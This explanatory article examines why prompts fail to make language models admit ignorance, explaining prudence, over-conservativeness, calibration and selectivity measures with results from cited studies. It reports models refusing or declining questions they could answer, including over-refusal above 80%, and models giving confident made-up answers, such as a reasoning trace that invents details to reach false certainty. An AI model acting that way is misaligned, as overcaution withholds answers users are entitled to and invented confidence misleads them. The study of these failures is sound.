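# Why prompting fails to make language models admit uncertainty: low prudence, over-conservativeness and the remedies

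## What it means for a model to admit that it does not know

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict which word comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and many people use them to look up facts. The models have learned many facts, but far from all of them, and they often answer even when a question is about something they haven't learned. Researchers call these plausible but made-up answers hallucinations. A model could avoid them by saying "I don't know", and the simplest way to get it to do that is to ask for it in the prompt.

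In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. Commercial chatbots make similar errors. In November 2025, for *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for and got three different wrong expansions.

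A model that doesn't know the birthday could reply in four ways. It could state a date flatly, as DeepSeek-V3 did. It could hedge, as in "I'm not certain, but I think it's in June". It could attach a number, as in "15 June, with about 10% confidence". Or it could say "I don't know". The 10% figure is far too high, because a blind guess at a birthday is right one time in 365, or about 0.3% of the time. The hedge is only useful if the model leaves it off when it does know, because readers learn nothing from "I'm not certain" if it comes before every answer.

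Abstention means declining to answer for lack of knowledge. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) calls a reply that explicitly admits this lack an "idk response". The percentage is a stated confidence, and so is a phrase like "fairly sure". Yang and colleagues detect idk responses by searching for wordings such as "not familiar with" or "I'm not able to". The hedged reply about June contains none of them, so they would count it as a wrong answer. The grading instructions in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) count expressions of high uncertainty as abstentions, so the same reply would probably qualify. Abstention figures from different studies therefore don't always measure the same thing.

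### Honesty, truthfulness and refusal

Researchers usually treat admitting ignorance as part of honesty. In *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) reviewed competing definitions and settled on two requirements: self-knowledge, which means recognising what one knows and doesn't know, and self-expression, which means conveying this faithfully. Some researchers require more. In *BEHONEST*, Chern, Hu and colleagues (2024) also test whether a model will deceive to reach a goal and whether its answers change when a question is reworded.

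The birthday answers could come from a failure of either requirement. DeepSeek-V3 may have lacked self-knowledge, with nothing inside it that distinguished this birthday from the ones it had learned. Or it may have had some internal signal of doubt that the reply didn't reflect. (Li and colleagues mostly apply "self-expression" to facts that a model holds and fails to produce, but a model can also fail to express its doubt.) The two failures look identical from outside. A request for candour might well lead a model to express doubt that is already there, but it is much harder to see how it could supply a missing signal.

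Honesty in this sense is separate from truthfulness, which is agreement with the facts. Yang and colleagues imagine a model whose training texts named Abraham Lincoln as the first president of the United States. If it answers "Lincoln", it is honest but wrong. Greater honesty would not correct the answer, because the model has no uncertainty to report. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that such learned falsehoods are rare for ordinary trivia and that most wrong answers there are made up.

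Abstention also differs from a safety refusal. A model that declines to explain how to build a weapon may know how to do it. People decide which requests are harmful and can apply the same standard to every model, but models differ in what they know, so one ought to decline a question that another ought to answer. Yang and colleagues have some evidence that the two behaviours change separately. They trained a model to admit ignorance and then gave it 700 prompts that might elicit harmful replies. Their grader judged 666 of the model's replies safe before the training and 662 or 669 afterwards, depending on the training method. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that abstention studies nevertheless often treat knowledge gaps, ambiguous questions and ethical concerns as triggers of a single capability.

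### How researchers decide what a model knows

To check whether a model admits ignorance, a researcher first needs to find out what it doesn't know. Training data can't establish this, because developers seldom disclose it and models don't retain everything in it. Yang and colleagues therefore judge by behaviour, treating an answer as known if the model answers the question correctly and as unknown otherwise. To label questions for training, they sample ten answers to each with some randomness, and in their main setting they count the answer as known if at least one of the ten is correct. Chern and colleagues also rely on repeated sampling.

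One weakness of this proxy is that lucky guesses can count as knowledge. If one correct answer in ten tries is enough to label a question "known", a model guessing blindly among four options would earn that label about 94% of the time, assuming the guesses are independent. For a model guessing a birthday, the figure is under 3%. The proxy is therefore much more reliable when the model has to produce the answer itself.

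It also errs in the other direction. A model may hold a fact and fail to recall it, and Yang and colleagues note that merely rephrasing a question can turn a right answer into a wrong one. They defend the proxy on practical grounds: a model should decline whatever it can't answer correctly, whether or not the fact is in there somewhere. For someone who just wants reliable answers that seems right to me​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​

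asure, because a fact that the model can't produce is of no use to them. The proxy is weaker as evidence of what a model can recognise about itself, and the prudence and over-conservativeness scores, the main yardsticks for idk responses, both rest on it.

Most experiments draw on the same few sets of questions. TriviaQA holds tens of thousands of quiz questions with short answers. PopQA includes questions about obscure people, places and works. SimpleQA consists of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them hard, such as one asking for the years in which a certain Mexican general was vice president. In SelfAware, 31% of the 3,369 questions have no settled answer, for example because they are philosophical or purely subjective. A model can learn to recognize such questions from their wording, but the wording of the birthday question doesn't show whether the model knows the answer. A good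 result on SelfAware is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognize ordinary gaps in its knowledge.

### Calibration, and why it isn't enough

When a model states its confidence, researchers can compare that confidence with how often the model is right. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, just as it should rain on 80% of the days when a good forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain.

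Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 50% confidence on 60 of them and gets 30 right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. On the other 40 it states 90% confidence and gets 30 right, or 75%, so it is overconfident by 15 points. The usual summary, expected calibration error, is the average of these gaps, weighted by each group's share of the answers. Here it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06, where 0 would be ideal.

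A model can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe a model that states 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. If the model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a cut-off, any cut-off below 60% keeps all the errors, and any cut-off above 60% rejects all the correct answers.

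This model lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The common measure is AUROC, which *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting one half. Stating 60% for every answer scores 0.5, the same as chance. A model that stated 95% for every right answer and 90% for every wrong one would be badly calibrated but score a perfect 1.0, and rejecting answers below 93% would remove all its errors.

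The gap also appears in real data. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three confidence signals with nearly the same calibration error, between 0.036 and 0.043. Yet a signal based on the model's behaviour had more than twice the resolution of its stated confidence, meaning it sorted answers into groups whose accuracy differed far more. The three errors were measured on somewhat different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also reports datasets on which a model's confidence looked much the same whether it was right or wrong.

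A model that can't reliably tell its correct answers from its wrong ones must withhold many correct answers to reduce its errors by abstaining. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in published work on realistic factual questions, it still had to withhold about 28%.

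A model that abstains more does not necessarily abstain better. Suppose a model would get 60 questions right and 40 wrong, and it declines to answer 40 of the 100. If it picks those 40 at random, it will on average avoid 16 errors and lose 24 correct answers. If it picks perfectly, it will avoid all 40 errors and lose no correct answers. Both cases have the same 40% abstention rate but differ in selectivity, which is how well the abstentions match the questions the model would get wrong.

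### Ways to change what a model does

Prompting is the easiest remedy because it changes only the text the model reads, not the model itself. For instance, any user can add to a question that "I don't know" is an acceptable reply.

The user can also put in-context examples in the same text, placing a few sample questions and replies before the real question. Some of the replies are ordinary answers and at least one is an idk response, and the model tends to continue the pattern. This too leaves the model itself unchanged.

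Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on chosen examples. To teach abstention, Yang and colleagues took 8,000 TriviaQA questions and paired the ones their model didn't know with an apology and an admission that it couldn't answer. Choosing examples is difficult because the right ones depend on the model. If an example pairs "I don't know" with a question the model can answer, it trains the model to withhold correct answers.

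In preference training, people compare and rate alternative replies, and often a second model learns to imitate their ratings. Training then pushes the language model towards the kind of reply that rates higher. If raters like confident answers, the model will gradually answer more confidently.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Preference training often works this way, using a score that imitates raters' judgments. The score can also come from an answer key, in which case the developer must decide how many points to give an abstention.

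### The puzzle

Some chat models often give wrong answers even when told to answer only if confident, though they can follow fairly intricate instructions about format, length and tone. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) gave models 6,000 expert-level questions on 42 topics. They told every model to answer only if it was confident, and that abstaining was better than getting the answer wrong. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, and Grok 4 each answered 39% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it failed to get right, and Grok 4 to 64%. GPT-5 therefore gave a wrong answer to roughly half of all the questions.

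Knowing more doesn't seem to make a model better at admitting what it doesn't know. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but it gave wrong answers to just 26% of the rest. These models are from late 2025, and newer scores aren't exactly comparable because, as Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page explains, the firm has since removed questions that had become too easy.

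Asking models to admit what they don't know works poorly, and unevenly across models. Yona and colleagues suspect that models often have no reliable internal signal separating what they know from what they don't, in which case a model would have little basis for following the instruction. Kalai and colleagues blame the usual ways of grading models, which reward guessing over abstaining. If they are right, a model may have the signal and still guess.

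## How prudence and over-conservativeness are measured, and how prompting scored

Every model in the AA-Omniscience test received the same instruction to answer only if confident, so the results show how models behave with that instruction but not how much of the behaviour it caused. To measure its effect, researchers have to run the same questions with and without it. Yang and colleagues built their measurements around this comparison in 2023 and presented them at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. The terms "prudence score" and "over-conservativeness score" come from their paper.

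### Comparing replies before and after

Their prompt asks the model to answer the question and adds, "If you don't know the answer to the question, it is appropriate to say", followed by a ready-made apology for not being able to answer. It contains no examples and mentions no penalty for a wrong answer.

The researchers ask the model a set of questions, then add the prompt (or fine-tune the model) and ask the same questions again. Each reply is correct, wrong or an idk response, so the two replies to a question place it in one of nine cells. The table below shows the numbered cells with invented counts for 100 questions.

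| | Correct before | Wrong before | Idk before |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct after** | (1) 50 | (2) 3 | (3) 1 |
| **Wrong after** | (4) 4 | (5) 23 | (6) 1 |
| **Idk after** | (7) 6 | (8) 9 | (9) 3 |

This model originally answered 60 questions correctly. With the prompt it declines six of them, which are in cell 7. Writing N7 for the count in cell 7, and so on:

over-conservativeness = N7 / (N1 + N4 + N7) = 6 / 60 = 10%

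The prudence score covers the questions that the model couldn't answer. It leaves out cells 2 and 3, because the model got those four questions right the second time. Of the remaining 36, the model declined 12:

prudence = (N8 + N9) / (N5 + N6 + N8 + N9) = 12 / 36 = 33.3%

The honesty score is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness. Here it is (33.3 + 90) / 2, or about 61.7.

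That score sounds better than it is, because a model that abstains at random scores 50 however often it abstains. Suppose a model declines 30% of questions by chance. It will decline about 30% of those it can't answer and 30% of those it can, for an honesty score of (30 + 70) / 2 = 50. If it declines 80% at random, it scores (80 + 20) / 2 = 50. Declining every question or none also scores 50. The invented model is therefore about 12 points above chance, while a perfect model would be 50 points above it.

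### What the permission prompt achieved

Yang and colleagues tested the prompt on LLaMA2-Chat-13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. It is small and old by today's standards, so its scores are now mostly history. The experiment is still useful because it compared the prompt with four kinds of fine-tuning on the same questions. ABSOLUTE taught the model to give idk responses to questions it didn't know. CONFIDENCE-NUM and CONFIDENCE-VERB also taught it to state its confidence, as a percentage or a phrase, and MULTISAMPLE trained it on all ten sampled replies to each question. These are the results on TriviaQA, in percent:

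| | None | Permission prompt | ABSOLUTE | CONFIDENCE-NUM | CONFIDENCE-VERB | MULTISAMPLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prudence | 0 | 33.77 | 47.70 | 61.11 | 58.91 | 67.72 |
| Over-conservativeness | 0 | 12.50 | 9.94 | 12.38 | 10.68 | 15.89 |
| Honesty | 50.00 | 60.64 | 68.88 | 74.37 | 74.12 | 75.91 |
| Accuracy | 73.71 | 64.70 | 71.30 | 69.80 | 73.34 | 68.88 |

With the prompt, the model declined about a third of the questions it couldn't answer and answered the rest wrongly. It also declined one in eight of the questions it had previously got right, and its accuracy fell by nine points.

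One in eight may not sound like much, but the model could answer most of TriviaQA to begin with. Out of 100 questions it could answer about 74, and it declined about nine of those. It also declined about nine of the other 26. So roughly half of its abstentions were on questions it could have answered. (This estimate ignores any questions that the model got right only with the prompt.)

The F1 score, which Li and colleagues note is used in many studies, would have made this more obvious. It combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines, much like prudence. Precision is the share of the model's abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions, which is only about 50% here.

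The evaluation also used three other sets of questions. Non-AmbigQA contains questions with one clear answer. PUQA contains 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, which the model could not have known about, so it measures only prudence. PKQA contains 1,000 questions the model could already answer, so it measures over-conservativeness.

| | None | Permission prompt | ABSOLUTE | CONFIDENCE-NUM | CONFIDENCE-VERB | MULTISAMPLE |
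|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-AmbigQA prudence | 0.11 | 19.81 | 30.98 | 47.30 | 51.11 | 64.73 |
| Non-AmbigQA over-conservativeness | 0 | 5.03 | 9.80 | 12.22 | 13.62 | 24.37 |
| Non-AmbigQA honesty | 50.06 | 57.39 | 60.59 | 67.54 | 68.74 | 70.18 |
| Non-AmbigQA accuracy | 49.63 | 46.91 | 47.51 | 47.02 | 49.54 | 44.26 |
| PUQA prudence | 0 | 28.90 | 34.20 | 87.30 | 79.90 | 86.20 |
| PKQA over-conservativeness | 0 | 1.50 | 8.00 | 5.10 | 3.60 | 9.40 |
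| PKQA accuracy | 100.00 | 96.80 | 95.90 | 96.00 | 96.80 | 96.20 |

Prompting was the least over-conservative of the five interventions on both Non-AmbigQA and PKQA. On PKQA, the prompted model declined just 1.5% of the questions, against 3.6% to 9.4% for the four fine-tuned variants. On TriviaQA, three of the fine-tuned variants declined fewer answerable questions than the prompted model did, although the difference for CONFIDENCE-NUM was only 0.12 points. The fourth, MULTISAMPLE, declined more.

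Low prudence is a much more consistent problem. Prompting had the lowest prudence of the five methods on all three test sets that measure it. On PUQA, the model gave wrong answers to about 71% of questions about papers it couldn't have known, even though the prompt allowed it to decline. ABSOLUTE did only slightly better, so fine-tuning doesn't always solve the problem.

### Abstaining more often and abstaining more selectively

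A low prudence score could mean that the model abstains too rarely or that it abstains on the wrong questions. Signal detection theory can separate these two causes.

Suppose each question produces a level of uncertainty in the model, which is higher on average for questions it can't answer, and the model abstains whenever that level passes a cut-off. If a prompt lowers the cut-off, the model will decline more of the questions it can't answer, but also more of those it can. Prudence and over-conservativeness will both rise, although the model's ability to tell the two groups apart hasn't changed.

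The theory measures that ability by the distance between the two groups' average doubt, in standard deviations. The usual symbol is d′, pronounced "d prime". Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use it to study how models decide whether to act. Applied to abstention, their formula becomes:

d′ = z(prudence) − z(over-conservativeness)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. For the prompt on TriviaQA, z(33.77%) is −0.42 and z(12.50%) is −1.15, so their difference, d′, is 0.73. Random abstention gives a d′ of 0. A second number, c, locates the cut-off and equals minus half the sum of the two z values. A higher c means the model has a higher threshold for abstaining.

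Yang and colleagues don't report either number. The values below are calculated from their published scores, on the assumption that doubt is equally spread out in both groups of questions.

| Intervention | TriviaQA d′ | TriviaQA c | Non-AmbigQA d′ | Non-AmbigQA c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| ABSOLUTE | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| CONFIDENCE-NUM | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
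| CONFIDENCE-VERB | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| MULTISAMPLE | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

On TriviaQA, all four kinds of fine-tuning made the model more selective than the prompt did. For ABSOLUTE and the two CONFIDENCE variants, this conclusion doesn't depend on the assumption about spread, because they had higher prudence and lower over-conservativeness than the prompt, and no shift in the cut-off could produce both.

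If a more insistent prompt moved only the cut-off, d′ would stay at 0.73 and the honesty score could rise to about 64.3 at most. That is less than four points above the permission prompt's score and still below ABSOLUTE's 68.88. To reach 64.3, the model would have to decline about 36% of the questions it could answer.

The results on Non-AmbigQA are less favorable to fine-tuning. The prompt and ABSOLUTE both had a d′ of about 0.8, so ABSOLUTE's three-point lead in honesty seems to come from abstaining more often. All the fine-tuned variants were also less selective than on TriviaQA, the source of their training questions, whereas the prompt did about equally well on both. Some of what the variants learned may have been specific to TriviaQA.

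The assumption of equal spread matters more for this tie. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of the theory in which one group varies more than the other, and *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) applies unequal spreads to free-form factual questions. If the spreads differ, moving the cut-off can change d′ by itself. Estimating the spreads requires results at several cut-offs, but Yang and colleagues provide only one per intervention. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 in d′ are therefore weak evidence of a real change.

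In a later paper, *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025), Pan, Xu and colleagues gave the same models SimpleQA questions under four system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), each encouraging more abstention than the one before. They then asked the declined questions again and required an answer, to find out whether the models would have answered correctly.

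The Refusal Index is the rank correlation between how likely a model is to decline a question and how likely it is to get the question wrong. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to miss, and 0 if there is no relation. Across the five models reported, the standard deviation of the abstention rate between prompts averaged 39% of its mean, compared with 9% for the Refusal Index. Asking for more caution mostly changed how often the models abstained, and did little to improve which questions they declined.

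Gemma-3-12B, a small model from Google, was an exception. Its index varied by 23% and was clearly higher under the prompt that produced the most abstentions. A prompt can therefore improve selectivity in at least one model.

Pan and colleagues also compared 16 models and found that more accurate models were not reliably more selective. Accuracy accounted for only about 24% of the differences in the index. The developer mattered more, and Claude models scored highest. Similarly, on AA-Omniscience, Claude 4.5 Haiku was much less accurate than GPT-5 but better at withholding wrong answers.

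Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, report a similar pattern for refusals of harmful requests across 13 models.

### Weaknesses of the honesty score

The honesty score can't separate the cut-off from selectivity, because it averages prudence with 100% minus over-conservativeness. A model with 30% prudence and 5% over-conservativeness scores 62.5, and so does a model with 95% prudence and 70% over-conservativeness. Users would find them very different, because the first usually fails to admit ignorance and the second declines most of the questions it could answer.

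Such pairs occur in practice. Dong and colleagues describe two models that had to decide whether a request called for using a tool, such as a search function. Their balanced accuracy, which averages two rates as the honesty score does, was 0.65 and 0.64. One model rarely used the tool even when it should have, while the other used it on most requests, including many that didn't need it. The scores don't show which model should use the tool more and which should use it less.

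Newer composite measures have the same limitation. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) gave 14 models the same 3,000 questions and combined several aspects of honesty into one score, which ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.81 for Claude-5-Sonnet. Models with similar scores may still differ in when they answer and how much confidence they express, so the paper also reports the component scores.

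*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) uses a stricter design for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. It pairs each task the agent should perform with a nearly identical one it should decline, and gives credit only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that always acts or always declines scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models reached 59.5%. Such pairs would be harder to build for factual questions, because each would need one fact that the model knows and a similar one that it doesn't, and different models know different facts.

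Averaging the two rates also hides how many questions each one covers. On TriviaQA, the permission prompt avoided roughly nine wrong answers per 100 questions and lost about nine correct ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least as much harm as a correct answer does good. On Non-AmbigQA, where the model knew only half the answers, the prompt avoided about ten wrong answers per 100 questions and lost two or three correct ones. That is a far better result, yet the prompt's honesty score was lower on Non-AmbigQA (57.39) than on TriviaQA (60.64).

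The self-knowledge rate that Chern and colleagues use avoids this problem. It is the share of all questions that the model either knows and answers correctly or doesn't know and declines, so every question counts equally. It also drops when a correct answer turns into a wrong one, which the honesty score does not. In the invented example, the honesty score would be the same if the model had kept answering the four questions in cell 4 correctly. But the self-knowledge rate still counts a wrong answer about a drug dose the same as one about a football match.

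Lucky guesses cause a different kind of error. A model that knows nothing about 100 yes-or-no questions might guess and get 50 right. If a prompt then leads it to decline all 100, as it should, its prudence is 100%, but so is its over-conservativeness, because the 50 lucky guesses count as things it knew. Its honesty score stays at 50. Li and colleagues describe a benchmark that reduces this problem by sampling several answers to each question and counting it as known only if enough of them are correct.

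Finally, the scores depend on a search for particular phrases. Both the permission prompt and the fine-tuning give the model a stock apology, which makes its idk responses easy to find. The original model was given no such wording. If it sometimes expressed doubt in other words, the search would have missed it, and part of the measured gain in prudence would be only a change in phrasing.

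## Permission to say "I don't know" and examples that show it

The permission prompt that Yang and colleagues tested allows a model to decline a question and supplies the wording of an apology for doing so. It can't identify the questions the model would get wrong, because the person who writes the prompt doesn't know which ones they are. It also doesn't specify how much doubt justifies declining. In-context examples provide a little more information by showing what an admission of ignorance should look like and roughly how often to expect one.

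### Instructions against examples in 2023

In an early study, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods. They collected the SelfAware questions, 1,032 of which have no settled answer, and tried three prompts on OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT models. The first prompt was just the question. The second added that if a question was unanswerable or unknowable, it was "appropriate to say" that the answer is unknown. The third contained six sample questions with replies, three of which ended with "the answer is unknown".

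Yin and colleagues used F1 to score how well models identified unanswerable questions. Adding the instruction or the examples raised the score, and the examples raised it more. For davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, they reported that examples improved the score by 27.96% over the bare question. Davinci had only learned to continue text, so a bare question gave it little indication of what kind of reply the researchers wanted. With examples, it scored much closer to its successors, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. GPT-4 scored 75.47% on a sample of 100 questions with the instruction alone, while two human volunteers averaged 84.93%.

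Besides the telltale wording, the scoring also makes these gains a poor measure of how models handle ordinary ignorance. The other 2,337 questions count as answerable because Wikipedia covers them, but GPT-4 answered only 42.64% of them correctly, and the older text-davinci-001 only 10.61%. A model's F1 score falls if it admits that it doesn't know one of these answers, but stays the same if it makes one up. A prompt could therefore raise the score without making the model any less likely to invent a fact such as a birthday.

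Part of the gain may also come from phrasing. The researchers detected uncertainty by comparing each reply with 16 reference sentences, the first of which is "The answer is unknown." Both the instruction and the examples included those words, but the bare question did not.

### What a declined example shows

The prompts that Pan and colleagues used on SimpleQA illustrate the limits of examples. Each prompt begins with ten sample questions and their replies. One question asks what year Baleka Mbete became deputy president of South Africa. The reply is "UNANSWERED" in the prompt that encourages the most abstention, and "2008" in the prompt that requires an answer.

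Neither reply depends on whether the model knows the year. "UNANSWERED" is a good example of honest abstention for a model that doesn't know it, but for a model that does, it shows someone withholding a correct answer. Both models can learn the format of a reply from this example and, from all ten examples together, how often to abstain.

The survey by Li and colleagues similarly distinguishes two kinds of self-knowledge test. Model-agnostic tests use the same "known" and "unknown" questions for every model, while model-specific tests sort questions by whether a particular model answers them correctly. Fixed examples are model-agnostic, so they can't show a particular model what it doesn't know. SelfAware's examples avoid this problem by showing refusals only for questions that nobody can answer, such as whether nuclear war will break out in 2050, but they don't help a model judge whether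 it can answer a question about Baleka Mbete.

Pan and colleagues varied the instruction and the examples together:

| Intended abstention | Instruction, in short | Declined examples out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Answer only if confident | 0 |
| Normal | Be cautious; declining is allowed when unsure | 1 |
| High | Make reasonable guesses, but decline if not very confident | 4 |
| Highest | Be very cautious and prefer declining to a wrong answer | 6 |

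The numbers of declined examples are approximate because they varied somewhat by model and dataset. Somewhat oddly, the prompt meant to produce the least abstention says "Answer only if confident", which sounds stricter than permission to decline when unsure. Perhaps the ten answered examples outweigh that instruction, but the design can't confirm this because it never changes the two separately.

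### Did selectivity move?

Pan and colleagues had the model answer the questions it had declined. This let them sort every question into one of four groups, according to whether the model declined it and whether its answer was wrong. They calculate the Refusal Index from the sizes of these groups.

The calculation assumes that each question has two hidden scores, one for the model's tendency to decline it and one for its tendency to get it wrong. Together the scores follow a two-dimensional bell curve. The model declines when one score passes a cut-off and errs when the other passes a different cut-off. The overall rates of declining and of error fix both cut-offs, which leaves only the correlation between the scores, ρ, to estimate. The researchers pick the ρ that best fits the four groups and convert it into a rank correlation:

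Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2)

Suppose a model would get half of all questions wrong and declines half of them. If it declined at random, half of its abstentions would be on questions it would have got wrong. At the same rates, an index of 0.12, the lowest among the 16 models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), would raise that share to 54%. An index of 0.52, the highest (two Claude models), would raise it to 68%, which still leaves about a third of abstentions on questions the model could answer.

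The index changed much less than the abstention rate. Between the least and the most cautious prompt, it rose in three of the five models reported and fell in two, with changes ranging from −19% to +42%. Meanwhile, the share of questions the models answered correctly fell by an average of 80% of its mean.

The 42% belongs to Gemma-3-12B, the only model whose selectivity seemed clearly to improve. But Gemma answered only about 5% of the questions correctly, so it had very few correct answers to lose, which makes its index hard to estimate. The published 95% interval for the index runs from −0.07 to 0.19, which doesn't include the published estimate of 0.25. Gemma's result is therefore weaker evidence that a prompt can improve selectivity than it first appears.

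Drawing the examples from a model's own errors would at least pair "I don't know" with questions that model got wrong. These examples may or may not work better than others. Ten errors are a tiny sample of the questions a model can't answer, so they could help only if the model can generalize from something they share, such as being about obscure people. A fair test would compare them with ten questions that another model got wrong, using the same instruction and the same number of declined examples.

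### How sure is "sure"?

Words such as "confident" and "sure" don't specify how certain a model must be before it answers, and models apply very different thresholds. Pan and colleagues found that on SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 declined 6% of the questions and Claude 3.5 Haiku declined 93%.

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested whether 14 models answer factual questions better when they reason for longer. The researchers planned to tell every model to answer "only when you are sure of it", but GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined over 80% of the questions when given this instruction. The researchers called this over-refusal and dropped the instruction for those two models.

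Whether 80% is too much depends on the questions. Without the sentence, and with a low reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini answered 22.1% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. If it could perfectly identify its correct answers, it would decline about 78% of the questions, so a rate slightly above 80% is not necessarily a serious problem there. On FRAMES, another test set, whose questions each combine several facts, GPT-5 mini got 47.1% right and Claude Sonnet 4 got 52.8%. If they declined over 80% of those questions, they would lose at least 27 and 33 correct answers per 100 questions, respectively.

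A rough comparison of the two studies suggests that such caution prevents more wrong answers than correct ones. Without thinking or permission to abstain, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 23% of Zhao and colleagues' SimpleQA questions correctly and 37.5% wrongly. Under Pan and colleagues' prompts, it answered 9% correctly and about 6% wrongly. That is roughly 31 fewer wrong answers and 14 fewer correct ones per 100 questions, though the studies used different samples and settings. On these figures, a user who considers a wrong answer at least half as harmful as a correct one is useful should prefer the cautious version.

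Other models in Zhao and colleagues' study erred in the opposite direction. Without the sentence, Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, answered over 90% of the SimpleQA questions wrong. With the sentence, it answered 30% wrong but only 3.3% right, or about nine wrong answers for every correct one. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from over 70% wrong to 48.1%.

The same instruction can also affect the same model differently depending on how long it reasons. When OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b went from low to high reasoning effort, its share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined at low effort. In one case, its reasoning began with a scientist receiving an honour "maybe in 2005", added made-up supporting details, and ended "fairly sure" of the year, which was wrong. The model had no access to outside sources, so its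 reasoning added no new information, but it raised the model's confidence enough to satisfy the instruction.

Longer reasoning doesn't always have this effect. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors at high reasoning effort, and 93.1% of the SimpleQA errors it no longer made became abstentions. In both cases, the main change was in whether the model tried to answer.

### Adding an "Unknown" option

Permission can also take the form of an extra answer choice. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" to questions that all had a definite answer. The 2026 version of their paper covers three small, fast commercial models. The largest effects came from two sets of logic problems, FLD and FOLIO, in which the model reads some premises and decides whether a conclusion is true or false. The figures are percentages:

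| Model | Problems | Correct without the option | Correct with it | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FLD | 78.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FOLIO | 87.0 | 75.4 | 19.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 61.9 | 23.2 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FOLIO | 84.2 | 72.0 | 22.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FLD | 76.5 | 54.1 | 38.6 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FOLIO | 88.0 | 79.2 | 15.4 |

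When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose the meaningless word almost as often, and the rates changed by at most 6.2 points. One reply included an explanation that "Cerulean" was a placeholder for uncertainty. The researchers conclude that the extra option triggers the abstention and that the models are imitating a pattern from their training. In tests on open models, the effect appeared mainly after instruction training and was smaller in larger models.

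When they removed the option and asked the abandoned questions again, the models got about 66% right, which they take as their strongest evidence that the models could answer all along. However, guessing alone gets 50% on true-or-false questions. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so an accuracy of 66% means k is 32%. On that reading, about two thirds of the abstentions were on questions the model would have guessed. The other third would still be needless, so abstaining does some harm, but less than the drop in accuracy suggests.

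In a logic problem, "Unknown" can also mean that the premises don't settle the matter, which is a claim about the problem and not about the model. The models seem to have read it that way. When the researchers asked them why they had chosen "Unknown", they cited the problem itself in at least 94.6% of cases. They also chose it far more often on problems that really were undecidable. Many of these replies may therefore be mistaken judgments about the logic rather than admissions of ignorance.

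The same option that caused too much abstention on another kind of question did very little on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where the models probably used it too rarely. GPT-5.4-nano correctly answered about half of the questions in LogiQA, a set taken from Chinese civil-service exams. When offered "Unknown" as a fifth choice, it chose that answer only 5.6% of the time and got about 44% of the questions wrong.

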